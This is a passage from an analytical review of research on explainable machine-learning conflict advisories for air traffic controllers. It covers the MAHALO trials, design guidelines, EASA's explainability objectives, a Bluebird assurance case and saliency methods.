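The program used Q-learning, the method behind the Deep Q-Network in TAPAS. After trying a choice in simulation, it corrects its estimate of the reward that the choice will bring in that situation:

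new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets how much one attempt can change the estimate, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. MAHALO's researchers designed the reward to discourage detours and losses of separation.

To show how much the two settings matter, the table gives the turn A needs for two separations and two times of acting, calculated with the formula from the first section. The times are in minutes before A and B would meet if nobody acted.

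| When A turns | Turn for 7 miles of separation | Turn for 10.5 miles of separation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes before | 13° | 20° |
| 4 minutes before | 25° | 38° |

Once the learning program has chosen the settings, a conventional algorithm works out the rest using fixed geometry. *Human-interpretable Input* calls the learning program a "Supervisor" for this algorithm, and presents the arrangement as a middle ground between a fully learned system and one with no learning.

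The advisories differed between the two trials. In Italy they aimed for 6.6 miles of separation in one scenario and 7.7 in the other, with turns of about 15 degrees. They appeared 20 seconds into each scenario. In Sweden they aimed for about 10.5 miles and appeared after 96 to 114 seconds. Westin and colleagues attribute the differences to the options they gave the program, such as the separations and look-ahead times it could choose from.

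"Optimised" therefore means the best of the options the researchers allowed. A later turn that aims for more separation has to be larger and normally adds more distance, so a program that penalised detours probably would not have chosen the Swedish solution if the Italian one had been available. Westin and colleagues don't list the options for either trial.

The researchers had also developed a more ambitious program, which was meant to choose one of six heading changes itself, using the solution space diagram. It was to start by imitating solutions from a conventional algorithm and then improve through practice. Bonelli and colleagues describe this program as MAHALO's reinforcement-learning model, but Westin and colleagues write that both trials used the simpler program.

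Other work at Delft supports the more modest design. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning*, divided the work similarly for drones. Their learning program set the look-ahead time and decided whether a drone could change its heading, speed or height, and a geometrical method, the modified voltage potential, calculated the manoeuvre. This led to fewer losses of separation overall. In their earlier work, a program that learned the whole manoeuvre had performed worse than the geometrical method in dense traffic. They consider it impractical to leave manoeuvres entirely to reinforcement learning, because training would struggle to produce the desired behaviour.

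The design also makes the advice easier to explain. If a controller asks why aircraft A should turn 13 degrees and not 20, the short and true answer is that the system is aiming for 7 miles of separation and acting now. Only explaining why it chose 7 miles requires looking at the learned part.

### What the three displays showed

MAHALO showed the advisories from all three sources on the same three displays. The simplest display drew a line in the advised direction. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a short text about the solution, including its target CPA.

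Suppose the advice is for A to turn right by 15 degrees. The simplest display shows only the new heading. The diagram also shows that this heading lies about 5 degrees outside the forbidden zone, and it lets the controller look for other free headings. The text also gives the expected distance between the aircraft as they pass, 7.8 miles, which the diagram doesn't show because it marks only the 5-mile limit.

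According to *Human-interpretable Input*, the text was originally meant to explain why the system preferred one solution to another, for example because it involved a smaller detour. But Westin and colleagues describe the text in the trials as an explanation of the chosen solution with its target CPA, and don't mention any comparison with alternatives.

This is narrower than the project's definition of transparency, which refers to the "inner process" behind a solution. None of the displays showed which parts of the diagram had influenced the group network, or why the learning program had produced a particular separation.

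According to *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), the researchers deliberately concentrated on pictures that controllers could interpret rather than on making the models themselves explainable. They reasoned that controllers might not need as much insight into a neural network as its developers do.

The researchers also hoped that using the same diagram for the network and the controller would make the system easier to understand. The shared diagram shows the controller what information the network had, but not how the network used it. Two people can look at the same diagram and choose different headings for different reasons.

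The target CPA also had a different role in each kind of advisory. For an optimised advisory, it was part of the real reason, because the program set a separation and the heading was calculated from it. The group network, as Westin and colleagues describe it, output a range of headings directly, so the separation was presumably a result of the turn and not its purpose. The real reason for a personal advisory was that the controller had usually resolved the conflict that way, but including this in the text would have revealed where the advice came from.

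## MAHALO's trials: matching the controller mattered more than the display (2022)

MAHALO's researchers tested all nine combinations of three advice sources and three displays on experienced controllers in Italy and Sweden. The source of the advice clearly affected how controllers responded, although no source did best in every conflict. The display had no significant overall effect. The researchers had expected controllers to respond better when the display included more information about the advice, and the results made them doubt that providing more information was the right goal.

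### Two conflicts, nine times each

Each controller attended two sessions. In the first, the controller resolved 36 conflicts by hand, and the researchers based the personal and group advice on these solutions. The second session, six weeks later in Italy and four weeks later in Sweden, consisted of 18 short runs with advice. Bonelli and colleagues date the Italian trial to December 2021 and January 2022, and MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022) places the Swedish trial at the Malmö control centre in March and April 2022.

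The second session used only two conflicts. The aircraft's tracks crossed at 68 degrees in one and at 134 degrees, closer to head-on, in the other. In both, the aircraft were at the same level and had a predicted CPA of zero. Each controller saw each conflict nine times, once for each combination of source and display, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses across all nine. They varied the order of the runs to spread out the effects of practice and boredom.

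A run lasted two and a half minutes at twice real speed, with up to 22 aircraft in the sector. An automated agent did the routine work, such as taking over flights, handing them on and clearing them to climb or descend. The controller supervised it and had to respond to one advisory, which was always a new heading for one of the two aircraft. The controller could accept the heading, nudge it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. (Bonelli and colleagues say outright rejection was rare in Italy, but according to Westin and colleagues the Italian version had no such option.)

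The simulation then paused while the controller rated their agreement with the advisory from 0 to 100. Two more ratings, each from 1 to 6, covered whether the system had solved the conflict the way the controller would have and whether the controller could understand why it suggested that solution. Controllers rated their workload at the end of the run. The simulator also recorded the response time and how much the controller changed the CPA that the advisory aimed for.

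Accounts of the project disagree about how many people took part. Westin and colleagues count 34 and exclude two because of faulty data, which leaves 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Cocchioni and colleagues give 35 in their abstract and 36 in their text. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives 36, as does Linköping University's project page, *MAHALO*. The first session produced 1,296 solutions at 36 per person, which also implies 36 people. Two of them presumably missed the second session or were left out of Westin and colleagues' count for some other reason. Among the 32 included in the analysis, those in Italy averaged 21 years' experience and those in Sweden 16.5, compared with 2.5 for the controllers in MUFASA.

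### A different favourite in each conflict

The researchers analysed the two countries separately, because the advice and the available responses differed between them.

| Conflict | Agreement | Usual response | Average change to the advised CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised highest | Accepted optimised advice as given; nudged personal and group advice | Optimised 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
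| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised above group | Accepted personal advice as given; often nudged optimised advice; often nudged or reversed group advice | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group above optimised | Accepted personal and group advice as given; often nudged or reversed optimised advice | Optimised largest |

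For scale, taking 5 degrees off a 20-degree turn in the example from the first section changes the CPA by 2.6 miles.

Optimised advice clearly did best in one Italian conflict, where personal advice did badly, and clearly did worst in one Swedish conflict. Personal advice did well in Sweden. Results sometimes differed between measures even within a single conflict. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, controllers agreed with optimised advice about as much as with personal advice, yet on average they changed its CPA by nearly three times as much. They may have liked the manoeuvre but wanted less of it. The overall effect of source on the CPA was significant in that conflict, but no two sources differed significantly from each other.

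The source of the advice made a significant difference in eight of 16 tests, too many to put down to chance. The tests covered agreement, workload, response time and the change to the CPA, for two conflicts in each of two countries. For these measures, the researchers could separate the effect of the source from that of the display. Besides the differences in the table, Swedish controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice in the 68-degree conflict. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, workload ratings rose weakly as the advice became less personal.

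So the source mattered, but the trial doesn't support a general claim that personal advice works best. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official summary, likewise reports that personalisation affected responses "but not in a uniform direction". *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) also calls the effects inconsistent and suggests small samples or inconsistent controllers as possible causes.

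### Advice that felt like the controller's own

In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised advisories as more like their own solutions than the personal ones, even though the researchers had derived the personal ones from those solutions. The difference was significant on the simplest display. For many controllers, then, the personal advice didn't closely match how they solved the conflict. Westin and colleagues call the personal models the least stable of the three, because each was based on only six solutions to a conflict, and most controllers had varied theirs. For some controllers, two of the sources also produced similar advice, which would have made the sources even harder to compare.

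In each of the three conflicts where agreement depended on the source, controllers agreed most with the sources they rated as most like their own solutions. This pattern fits the theory of strategic conformance better than the comparison of labels does.

But the same person gave both ratings within about a minute, and a controller who liked an advisory may well have decided that they would have done the same. Controllers in the MUFASA follow-up made a similar mistake when they rated advice as closer to their own style because they thought it came from a human.

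*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes a study by Guleria and colleagues that gives independent support. The researchers generated one advisory that matched the controller's habits, one that minimised travel time and one in between. Controllers liked the matching advisory best, the compromise almost as much and the fastest route least. In other work, the same group compared two controllers closely. The more consistent one accepted a colleague's solution only if it looked identical to their own preferred solution, while the less experienced one sometimes adopted the colleague's solution as more efficient. Guleria and colleagues ask whether matching matters only to experienced controllers. MUFASA suggests that it matters to inexperienced ones too, since its controllers had little experience and still clearly preferred their own solutions.

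### How much room to leave

Westin and colleagues think the optimised advice did well in Italy and badly in Sweden largely because of its target separation. In Sweden the target was more than 10 miles, so a controller who normally leaves 7 or 8 would see an unnecessarily large turn.

This can't be the whole explanation. The researchers knew from the first session how much separation each controller usually left, and they divided the controllers into two equal groups by how far this was from the optimised target. The dividing line shows roughly how far the advice was from the typical controller's habit:

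| Conflict | Optimised target | Typical difference from controllers' habits | Agreement with optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | 2.4 miles | Highest of the three sources |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | 1.0 to 1.1 miles | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | 2.5 miles | Level with personal |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | 2.8 miles | Lowest |

Separation does not explain where the optimised advice did best. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the advice was closest to what controllers usually did, but it did best in the other Italian conflict, where the target was about as far from their habits as in the Swedish 68-degree one.

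Other differences may have mattered as much. The Italian advice came early and asked for turns of only about 15 degrees. The Swedish advice came later than most controllers would have acted, which left less time to see whether the turn was working. Swedish controllers also often reversed the turn in the advice they liked least, and a different separation wouldn't have fixed that. When the researchers changed the source of the advice, they also changed the timing, direction, size and target of the turn, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

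### Why the displays made so little difference

The display had no significant overall effect in any of the 16 tests, whereas the source had a significant overall effect in eight. Any trend in the display data was towards less favourable responses on the fuller displays.

The only significant evidence that the display mattered was an interaction, in which its effect depended on the source of the advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose from the simplest display to the fullest, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell (p = .011). If there were no real interactions, 16 independent tests would still have about a 16% chance of producing at least one result this strong. Why more information should make controllers agree less with personal advice is also hard to explain. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*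 repeats one possible reason from an earlier MAHALO paper, which is that a controller's habitual solution may be inefficient and a fuller display makes this easier to see.

The ratings of understanding are the most direct evidence on whether the displays explained anything. The statistical test for these ratings compared all nine combinations at once, so it can't isolate the display's effect. But Westin and colleagues also report the spread of the Swedish ratings. Three sources and two conflicts made six kinds of advice, and for four of them, the middle half of the ratings lay between 5 and 6 out of 6 even when the display showed only a line. Controllers evidently felt they understood this advice without help, so better displays had little room to raise the ratings.

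Controllers agreed least with the other two kinds, the group advice in the 68-degree conflict and the optimised advice in the 134-degree conflict. On the simplest display, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 6 for the group advice and from 3.8 to 6 for the optimised advice. On the fullest display, both ran from 3 to 5.3, so the added information does not seem to have helped the controllers who were puzzled by this advice.

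That isn't surprising, since no display gave the system's reason for its choice. Controllers may not even have needed the text to learn the target separation. The simulator's support tools, modelled on those at Maastricht, included one for verifying separation, so controllers could perhaps check the distance with any display.

The conflicts were also a poor test of explanations. Each involved only two aircraft, and several of ARTIMATION's experts said they had no use for advice in conflicts of that kind. By the last run, each controller had met both conflicts 15 times, six by hand and nine with advice. The researchers rotated the scenarios to disguise them, but a controller would hardly need an explanation of a pattern this familiar.

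The pause for the ratings gave controllers time to think about the advice again, so they may have understood it less well when they responded. In Malmö, the researchers also tracked eye movements, which could show whether controllers looked at the diagram and the text. Westin and colleagues don't include eye movements among their seven measures or report trust scores, although Bonelli and colleagues list trust in the questionnaire.

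With 18 and 14 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the displays. It is much better evidence that these displays had no large effect in these conflicts than that explanations in general have no effect.

### Did more information expose a mismatch?

Westin and colleagues offer another reason for the small average effect. Controllers who learn what separation the advice aims for can compare it with their own preference. The extra information should make the advice more attractive if the two are close and less attractive if they are far apart. These effects could cancel out when averaged over all controllers.

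To examine this, they compared how the two earlier groups responded to optimised advice only. One group's usual separation was closer to the optimised target than the other's. When the display showed more, the closer group generally responded as well or better, while the farther group tended to change the advice more and rate it lower. On the fullest display in the Italian 134-degree conflict, for instance, the median controller in the closer group left the CPA exactly as advised, while the median controller in the farther group changed it by 2.57 miles.

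The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from 84 comparisons (seven measures, three displays and four conflicts), of which about four would be significant by chance if the groups didn't differ. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, 10 of which favour the closer group. That is more than chance would readily produce, although the measures overlap and the comparisons aren't independent.

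One of the 11 seems to have the wrong label. The text assigns a difference in agreement on the fullest display (p = .031) to the Swedish 134-degree conflict, but the published test statistic gives that p-value only for two groups of nine, as in Italy. With Sweden's two groups of seven, it would give a p-value of about .3. The result almost certainly belongs to the Italian 134-degree conflict, where three other measures also favoured the closer group on the fullest display. With that correction, the significant differences fall like this:

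| | Line only | Line and diagram | Line, diagram and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1, favouring the farther group | 0 | 5, favouring the closer group |
| Sweden | 3, favouring the closer group | 1, favouring the closer group | 1, favouring the closer group |

The Italian results match what the theory predicts. When the display showed only a line, controllers with quite different habits responded similarly, and in one comparison the farther group agreed more. Once the text gave the target separation, the closer group responded better. In Sweden, however, most of the differences appeared on the simplest display.

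The advice may explain the contrast. A 15-degree turn looks much the same whether it will produce 6 miles of separation or 8, so an Italian controller might learn something from the text. The Swedish advice aimed for so much separation, so late, that a controller could probably see from the line alone that the turn was too big. If so, information about separation matters when the mismatch is hard to see.

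That remains a guess based on small groups. Westin and colleagues tested the groups separately on each display, and finding a significant difference on one display but not on another doesn't prove that the difference between the groups depended on the display. The groups were also less distinct than their names suggest, because the last controller in the closer group and the first in the farther group differed by at most about 0.2 miles.

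A fuller analysis might settle some of this, but none seems to have appeared in a journal. The project's seven publications listed on CORDIS are six conference papers and a white paper written with other projects. MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* lists a separate report on the field simulations, which would be the natural place to check the label.

### Should an explanation make controllers accept more advice?

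Westin and colleagues had assumed that a clearer display would lead to more acceptance and agreement. Based on these results, they now call it misleading to aim for that.

Suppose the advice is to turn aircraft A by 20 degrees, and the text gives a target CPA of 10.4 miles. One controller normally leaves about 10 miles, so accepts the advice. Another normally leaves about 8, so cuts the turn to 15 degrees. If the screen had shown only a line, both might have accepted. The text helps the second controller get their preferred separation, but it lowers the acceptance rate.

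The official summary on CORDIS extends the argument to a hypothetical system that works badly. If a display makes clear how such a system works, controllers should accept less of its advice, and that would be a success. Westin and colleagues therefore propose a different goal, helping controllers understand the advice well enough to judge whether it suits the situation.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it uses "unsuitable" both for advice that is wrong and for advice that the controller would have preferred to replace with something else. All of MAHALO's optimised advice aimed for more than the required 5 miles of separation, so a controller who changed it was usually exercising a preference. Such changes may be reasonable, because a controller who has to monitor the traffic afterwards needs to be comfortable with the plan. But they don't show that the display would help anyone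 notice a dangerous mistake.

The argument could also become impossible to test. If accepting advice that suits the controller and refusing advice that doesn't both count as success, someone has to decide which advice is suitable without looking at what the controller did. The division by usual separation partly does this, because it relies on behaviour from weeks earlier. But it covers only one feature of a solution, and most of these controllers weren't very consistent.

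Cocchioni and colleagues go further, writing that the results suggest personal advice on the simplest display brings the greatest benefit, and that controllers can do without transparency as long as the system "is doing the right thing". The evidence for this is mixed at best, since controllers preferred optimised advice to personal advice in the Italian 68-degree conflict. A controller who can't check the advice also can't know whether the system is doing the right thing this time, and controllers may have less reason to check advice that looks familiar.

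### What would count as success

Controllers may accept advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Bonelli and colleagues point out that time pressure can force controllers to accept solutions they disagree with, and two controllers in the MUFASA follow-up admitted to doing so. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that the advice is good, that controllers are busy or that they have stopped checking.

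According to SESAR JU, MAHALO's partners wanted trust to be "appropriate and calibrated", so that controllers trust a system as much as it deserves. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), from the British research project Bluebird, similarly treats trustworthiness as a question of whether a suggested clearance is appropriate in its context. To measure this, researchers would have to mix some faulty advice with the sound advice and count the responses to each separately. Here are some invented figures for two displays:

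| | Bare display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advisories accepted, out of 100 | 95 | 93 |
| Faulty advisories accepted, out of 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Overall acceptance | 95% | 86% |

The fuller display is probably better, even though controllers accept less advice overall when they use it. They catch eight faults with it, compared with one with the bare display, but they also refuse two more pieces of sound advice. A needless refusal takes up some of the controller's time, while a missed fault could lead to a loss of separation between two aircraft.

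The faults would need to be objective rather than matters of a controller's taste. One advisory might send an aircraft above its maximum altitude, and another might turn it towards a third aircraft that the resolver had overlooked. The solution space diagram could plausibly help controllers spot the second kind, because the advised heading would lie inside the third aircraft's forbidden zone. A text that only repeated the resolver's target separation would not help them spot it. MAHALO's trials did not include deliberately faulty advice, so they can't show whether the diagram helps in this way.

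Researchers would also have to measure the time and effort that checking takes. According to the CORDIS summary, an advisory can add to a controller's work, because the controller has to form a plan and also process the advisory and compare the two. In MAHALO, controllers faced only one conflict at a time, and an automated agent handled the rest of the traffic. A controller with a full sector might catch fewer faults on the fuller display simply for lack of time to look at it.

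## Design guidelines and European regulators' expectations after the trials (2023 to 2026)

MAHALO's researchers turned their results into guidelines for designers. *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, by Cocchioni and colleagues, lists twenty based on MAHALO alone. A second paper from 2023, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, lists twenty based on both MAHALO and ARTIMATION. Cocchioni and colleagues presented this second set to experts at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which was drafting its own expectations for AI in aviation.

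Controllers in the trials mostly asked for little explanation while they worked, but EASA expects a system to be able to provide explanations. Designers therefore have to find out whether one system can meet both demands.

### Personalising by separation

Thirteen of the twenty MAHALO guidelines concern personalisation. The most specific recommends matching the advice to each controller's preferred separation. Suppose aircraft A has to turn when it is 60 miles from the point where its track crosses aircraft B's. The system would advise a turn of about 13 degrees for a controller who usually leaves 7 miles between aircraft, and about 19 degrees for one who usually leaves 10.

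A controller's preferred separation distance is much easier to learn than their whole style of resolving conflicts. The 36 solutions that were too few to train MAHALO's personal networks might still give a fair estimate of that distance. A geometrical resolver could then use it as the target in conflicts the controller had never seen.

The evidence for this guideline is indirect because it comes from comparing controllers whose habits were closer to the optimised target with those further from it, not from comparing advisories that differed only in separation. A preferred distance also doesn't determine which aircraft to turn or in which direction.

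According to another MAHALO guideline, advice based on the group's preferences does not increase acceptance or agreement. This contradicts the project's own results, in which controllers agreed with group advice more than with optimised advice in one Swedish conflict. The second paper omits this guideline.

Both papers warn against a system that simply copies controllers, because this could make traffic flow less efficiently. They recommend that the system look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where reasonable, and explain any departures from them.

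### Does more information improve understanding?

Both sets include a guideline that more transparency improves understanding of the system, its advice or the situation. The trials give this little support, because the fuller displays did not clearly improve participants' ratings of their understanding in either project, and ARTIMATION's storyboard lowered them.

The guideline may still hold for better explanations, since neither project showed controllers much of the resolver's actual reasoning. The results fit much better with a related guideline, that more transparency won't necessarily make controllers accept or agree with advice.

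Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that personal advice on the simplest display brings the greatest benefit, which goes further than the published statistics support. Personal advice did well in Sweden, but the only significant evidence that it did better on a simpler display came from one Italian conflict. In that conflict, controllers didn't agree with personal advice more than with other advice overall.

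The second paper attributes the finding to both projects, but ARTIMATION can't support it because its researchers didn't vary how closely the advice matched each participant's own solution.

### When to explain, and when to leave the controller alone

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend concentrating explanations on cases where the controller and the system would act differently, or where the controller doesn't understand the advice. This makes sense, because few controllers will wonder why the system proposed what they were about to do. But to detect a disagreement, the system has to predict what the controller would have done, and MAHALO couldn't train a network to do that for individuals. The MAHALO paper mentions a simpler option, which is to let the controller ask the system why it proposed something. Neither project tested either option.

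The second set adds a guideline to provide transparency in tasks without time pressure. This guideline is based mainly on what ARTIMATION's participants said they wanted, and TAPAS's users said similar things. None of the projects gave the same people the same explanation with and without time pressure. For urgent conflicts, Cocchioni and colleagues think it is enough to show the separation that the advice aims for.

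They consider machine learning better suited to planning than to immediate conflicts, partly because they find it less predictable than a conventional algorithm. A trained network can give the same answer every time for the same traffic, so the difficulty is more that people can't foresee the answer.

Two further recommendations are to show advice before the controller has decided what to do, and to let controllers adjust, replace or reject it. In the Swedish trial, the optimised advice often appeared after the controller had decided. Cocchioni and colleagues believe the freedom to change advice is worth accepting that someone may turn an optimal manoeuvre into a slightly worse one. MAHALO's controllers generally liked being able to change advice, but none of them had to work without that option, so the trial can't show how much they gained from it.

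### Explanations for investigators and explanations for controllers

EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers. The explainability objectives described here come from Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, dated March 2024. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on "how an AI/ML application produces its results", with suitable detail and timing.

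Issue 02 separates two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need to examine the model in depth. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system at work, such as controllers and pilots.

EASA asks developers to record enough data for an investigator to reconstruct, in the right order, what information a resolver had, what it advised and what the controller did. An investigator would need this if, for example, a resolver turned aircraft A the wrong way and A passed 4 miles from aircraft B. The controller needs far less information, but needs it before A turns. TAPAS's flow managers worried that a system might favour certain airlines, which is mostly a matter for developers and authorities.

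How much explanation users need also depends on what the system does. At Level 1A it only supports the user's view of the situation, for example by predicting climbs more accurately, and EASA sees no need for new kinds of explanation. At Level 1B it helps the user choose an action, as an advisory does, and EASA begins to expect explanations. A Level 2 system can carry out actions itself under the user's oversight. (EASA's levels don't match those in the ATM Master Plan. TAPAS's level 3, in which the controller watched the system issue clearances, would roughly be Level 2 here.)

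EASA reasons that as systems make more decisions, users will know less about the logic behind those decisions, which could damage cooperation and trust. It also recognizes that an explanation should reduce trust when it reveals a malfunction.

The table lists the objectives that matter most for a conflict advisory and shows what each might mean for the advice "A: turn right 20 degrees".

| Objective | What the developer should do | Possible illustration |
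|---|---|---|
| EXP-11 | Present explanations "in a clear and unambiguous form" | The text names aircraft B, not just "traffic" |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the user can judge whether the action is appropriate | The controller can tell why 15 degrees wasn't enough |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and general trust in the system | A trainee sees more than an expert |
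| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available, considering time pressure, the user's needs and the effect on operations | The expected separation appears at once, and the rest can wait |
| EXP-16 | Let the user get an explanation, or more detail, on request | The controller can select the advisory and ask why |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | If the text gives B as the reason, B really did affect the choice |
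| EXP-19 | Tell the user about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | A warning appears when the traffic is unlike anything the system can handle |

EXP-12 allows different kinds of information, including a forecast of how far apart aircraft A and B will pass. EASA also says an explanation might contain the goal of the action, the context of the training, the usual way of reasoning, the circumstances the system considered, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. ARTIMATION's displays lacked the trade-offs.

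Nobody could read all this during a conflict, and EASA doesn't expect them to. In its notes on timing, EASA says that users don't need a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation and can get one afterwards. But in its notes on detail, it calls for concise explanations in such situations. It is therefore unclear whether a controller with five minutes to act should get a short explanation or none until afterwards.

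EASA also counts what users learn in training as a form of explainability, which it calls "latent". Someone who already knows how a system tends to behave can work out the reason for its advice without reading an explanation. ARTIMATION's researchers proposed much the same division between explanations given in training and those given on duty.

### The problem of validity

EXP-17 may be the hardest objective to meet. EASA suggests ways of meeting EXP-11 to EXP-16, but for EXP-17 it states only the objective.

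The trials show why developers would need more guidance. If a developer reported that decision trees like those in TAPAS matched the network in 94% of decisions, a regulator would still have to decide whether that made the explanations valid.

The target separation in MAHALO's text display was a real reason for the optimised advice but probably not for the group advice, so the same sentence could correctly explain the first and be misleading about the second.

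### From draft objectives to rules

None of these objectives is binding. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives but not yet definitive guidance. It covers mainly supervised learning, with some objectives for unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. That excludes TAPAS's conflict resolver and the learned part of MAHALO's optimised advice. ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm is also outside its scope, because it doesn't learn from data. Among the three projects' conflict resolvers, only the network behind MAHALO's group advice is clearly in scope.

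EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03 for a ten-week consultation, so the objectives may change. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3, where the system acts with little or no human involvement.

EASA has also begun formal rulemaking. Its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* dates the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was to last three months. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's subjects.

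Halldale quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing among those concerned. EASA doesn't appear to have published this proposal by early October 2026.

Issue 02 can build on existing specifications for designing flight decks to suit their crews, but it found no equivalent requirements for the design of air traffic controllers' equipment.

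### A British attempt to meet the objectives

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, show how developers might try to meet some of these objectives. They work on Project Bluebird, which develops AI agents that control simulated traffic, and on its digital twin, a virtual copy of British en-route airspace used to train and test the agents. Britain has its own aviation regulator, but the researchers use EASA's guidance because it is detailed and they expect the British guidance to resemble it.

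Their paper sets out an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a general claim into smaller ones and identifies the evidence each needs. Its general claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. One of the eleven main claims supporting it is that the agents can explain their plans "with sufficient accuracy and fidelity".

To support this claim, they call for several things:

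- a display that shows the traffic in the way controllers are used to seeing it
- the agent's plan, drawn on the radar picture and written out like a controller's flight strips
- circles around the aircraft that influenced a decision, with a separate check for each type of agent on what counts as relevant
- logs of the traffic, the clearances and the agent's performance, so that people can review its behaviour later

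They link these items to EASA's objectives. The plan and the relevant aircraft, for instance, help meet EXP-12, and the logs help meet EXP-09, the objective on recording data. In line with EXP-13, they don't want assessors to see every branch of an agent's decision process in real time.

Keane and colleagues rely on human judgement for validity, which they write "naturally comes from" experts' assessments of the agent's planning. The experts would check whether the circled aircraft are the ones they would have considered relevant.

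This would test whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is true. Suppose an agent turns aircraft A because of a quirk in its training, and the display circles B, the nearest aircraft. An expert would probably approve, because B is the aircraft a controller would worry about. Keane and colleagues define the twin's accuracy as how closely it matches real data. An accurate explanation would similarly match whatever produced the decision, but they don't say how to establish that for each kind of agent.

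The guidelines mention that counterfactual explanations could help. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the situation that would have led to a different decision, such as "if aircraft B had been 1,000 feet higher, aircraft A would not have turned". Researchers can check this in a simulator by moving B up 1,000 feet and running the agent again. If A still turns, B's level was not decisive.

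The method has its own limits, because several changes may be equally correct. If B were about 6 miles further back on its track, or 45 seconds later, A could also carry on and pass just over 5 miles from B. Someone has to decide which change would be most useful to a controller.

Keane and colleagues call their case a map of the evidence they still need, and don't claim to have assured the twin. They leave several of EASA's sections on explainability for a broader case. They examine two claims in depth, about generating traffic scenarios and predicting descents, but not the claim about explanations, for which they set no pass mark. The explanations are also mainly for experts who assess the agents and don't have to manage real traffic at the same time.

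### Would detail on request satisfy both sides?

Controllers' preferences and EASA's expectations overlap, despite apparent differences. Controllers in TAPAS wanted one solution by default and the option to look for more, and EASA's EXP-16 calls for explanations or extra detail on request. For aircraft A, the screen might show only the heading, the expected separation and when to turn back. If the controller asked why, it could add that the resolver's target is at least 10 miles of separation and that a 15-degree turn would give only 7.8. The full record would stay in the log for investigators.

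No trial in the three projects tested this arrangement during conflict resolution. ARTIMATION kept every display up for at least 30 seconds, and MAHALO's controllers couldn't choose how much to see. The nearest evidence comes from TAPAS's flow managers, who could open detailed explanations when they wanted and usually did so only for complex solutions. They were planning for the next day, so they had far more time than a controller has.

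Controllers also have to suspect that something is odd before they ask about it. They would probably question a strange manoeuvre, but might not question a faulty one that resembled their usual solution. Personalisation would make more of the advice look familiar.

Warnings under EXP-19 would help because controllers don't have to request them, but the system can warn only about conditions it can detect. TAPAS's resolver ignored altitude limits, so by itself it couldn't have warned a controller about an impossible climb.

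A developer could also satisfy the wording of EXP-16 with an explanation button that controllers never press. To test whether the button helps, researchers could include it in a trial with some deliberately faulty advisories and record how often controllers request explanations for sound and faulty ones, how long they spend on each explanation and whether they change their decision. If controllers requested explanations no more often for faulty advisories, the button would do little to help them catch mistakes on duty, though the explanations might still help an investigator afterwards.

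## Other sources of explanation: saliency, attention, stored knowledge and language models (2022 to 2026)

EASA wants explanations to be valid, so the reason on the screen has to be the one that produced the advice. TAPAS looked for reasons by copying its network into decision trees. Other researchers have looked for them in a network's calculations, in stored facts and rules, or in text from a language model. All of these can produce a plausible explanation, but showing that it is true is much harder. Controllers have tried systems based on stored facts and rules, but took no part in the saliency and attention studies described below.

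### Saliency: which inputs change the score

A saliency map shows how sensitive a network's output is to each of its inputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) tries one on a very simple problem. A single aircraft has to cross a 40-by-40-mile square of airspace from the middle of the top edge to the middle of the bottom edge, avoiding a circular no-fly zone with a 5-mile radius in the centre. At each step the aircraft can turn 5 degrees left or right, or keep its heading.

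The researchers trained a Deep Q-Network, the type that TAPAS used to set delays. Its six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. It produces a Q-value for each of the three actions. In training, the agent lost 200 points for entering the zone and 50 for touching the edge of the grid, and gained up to 200 for reaching the target.

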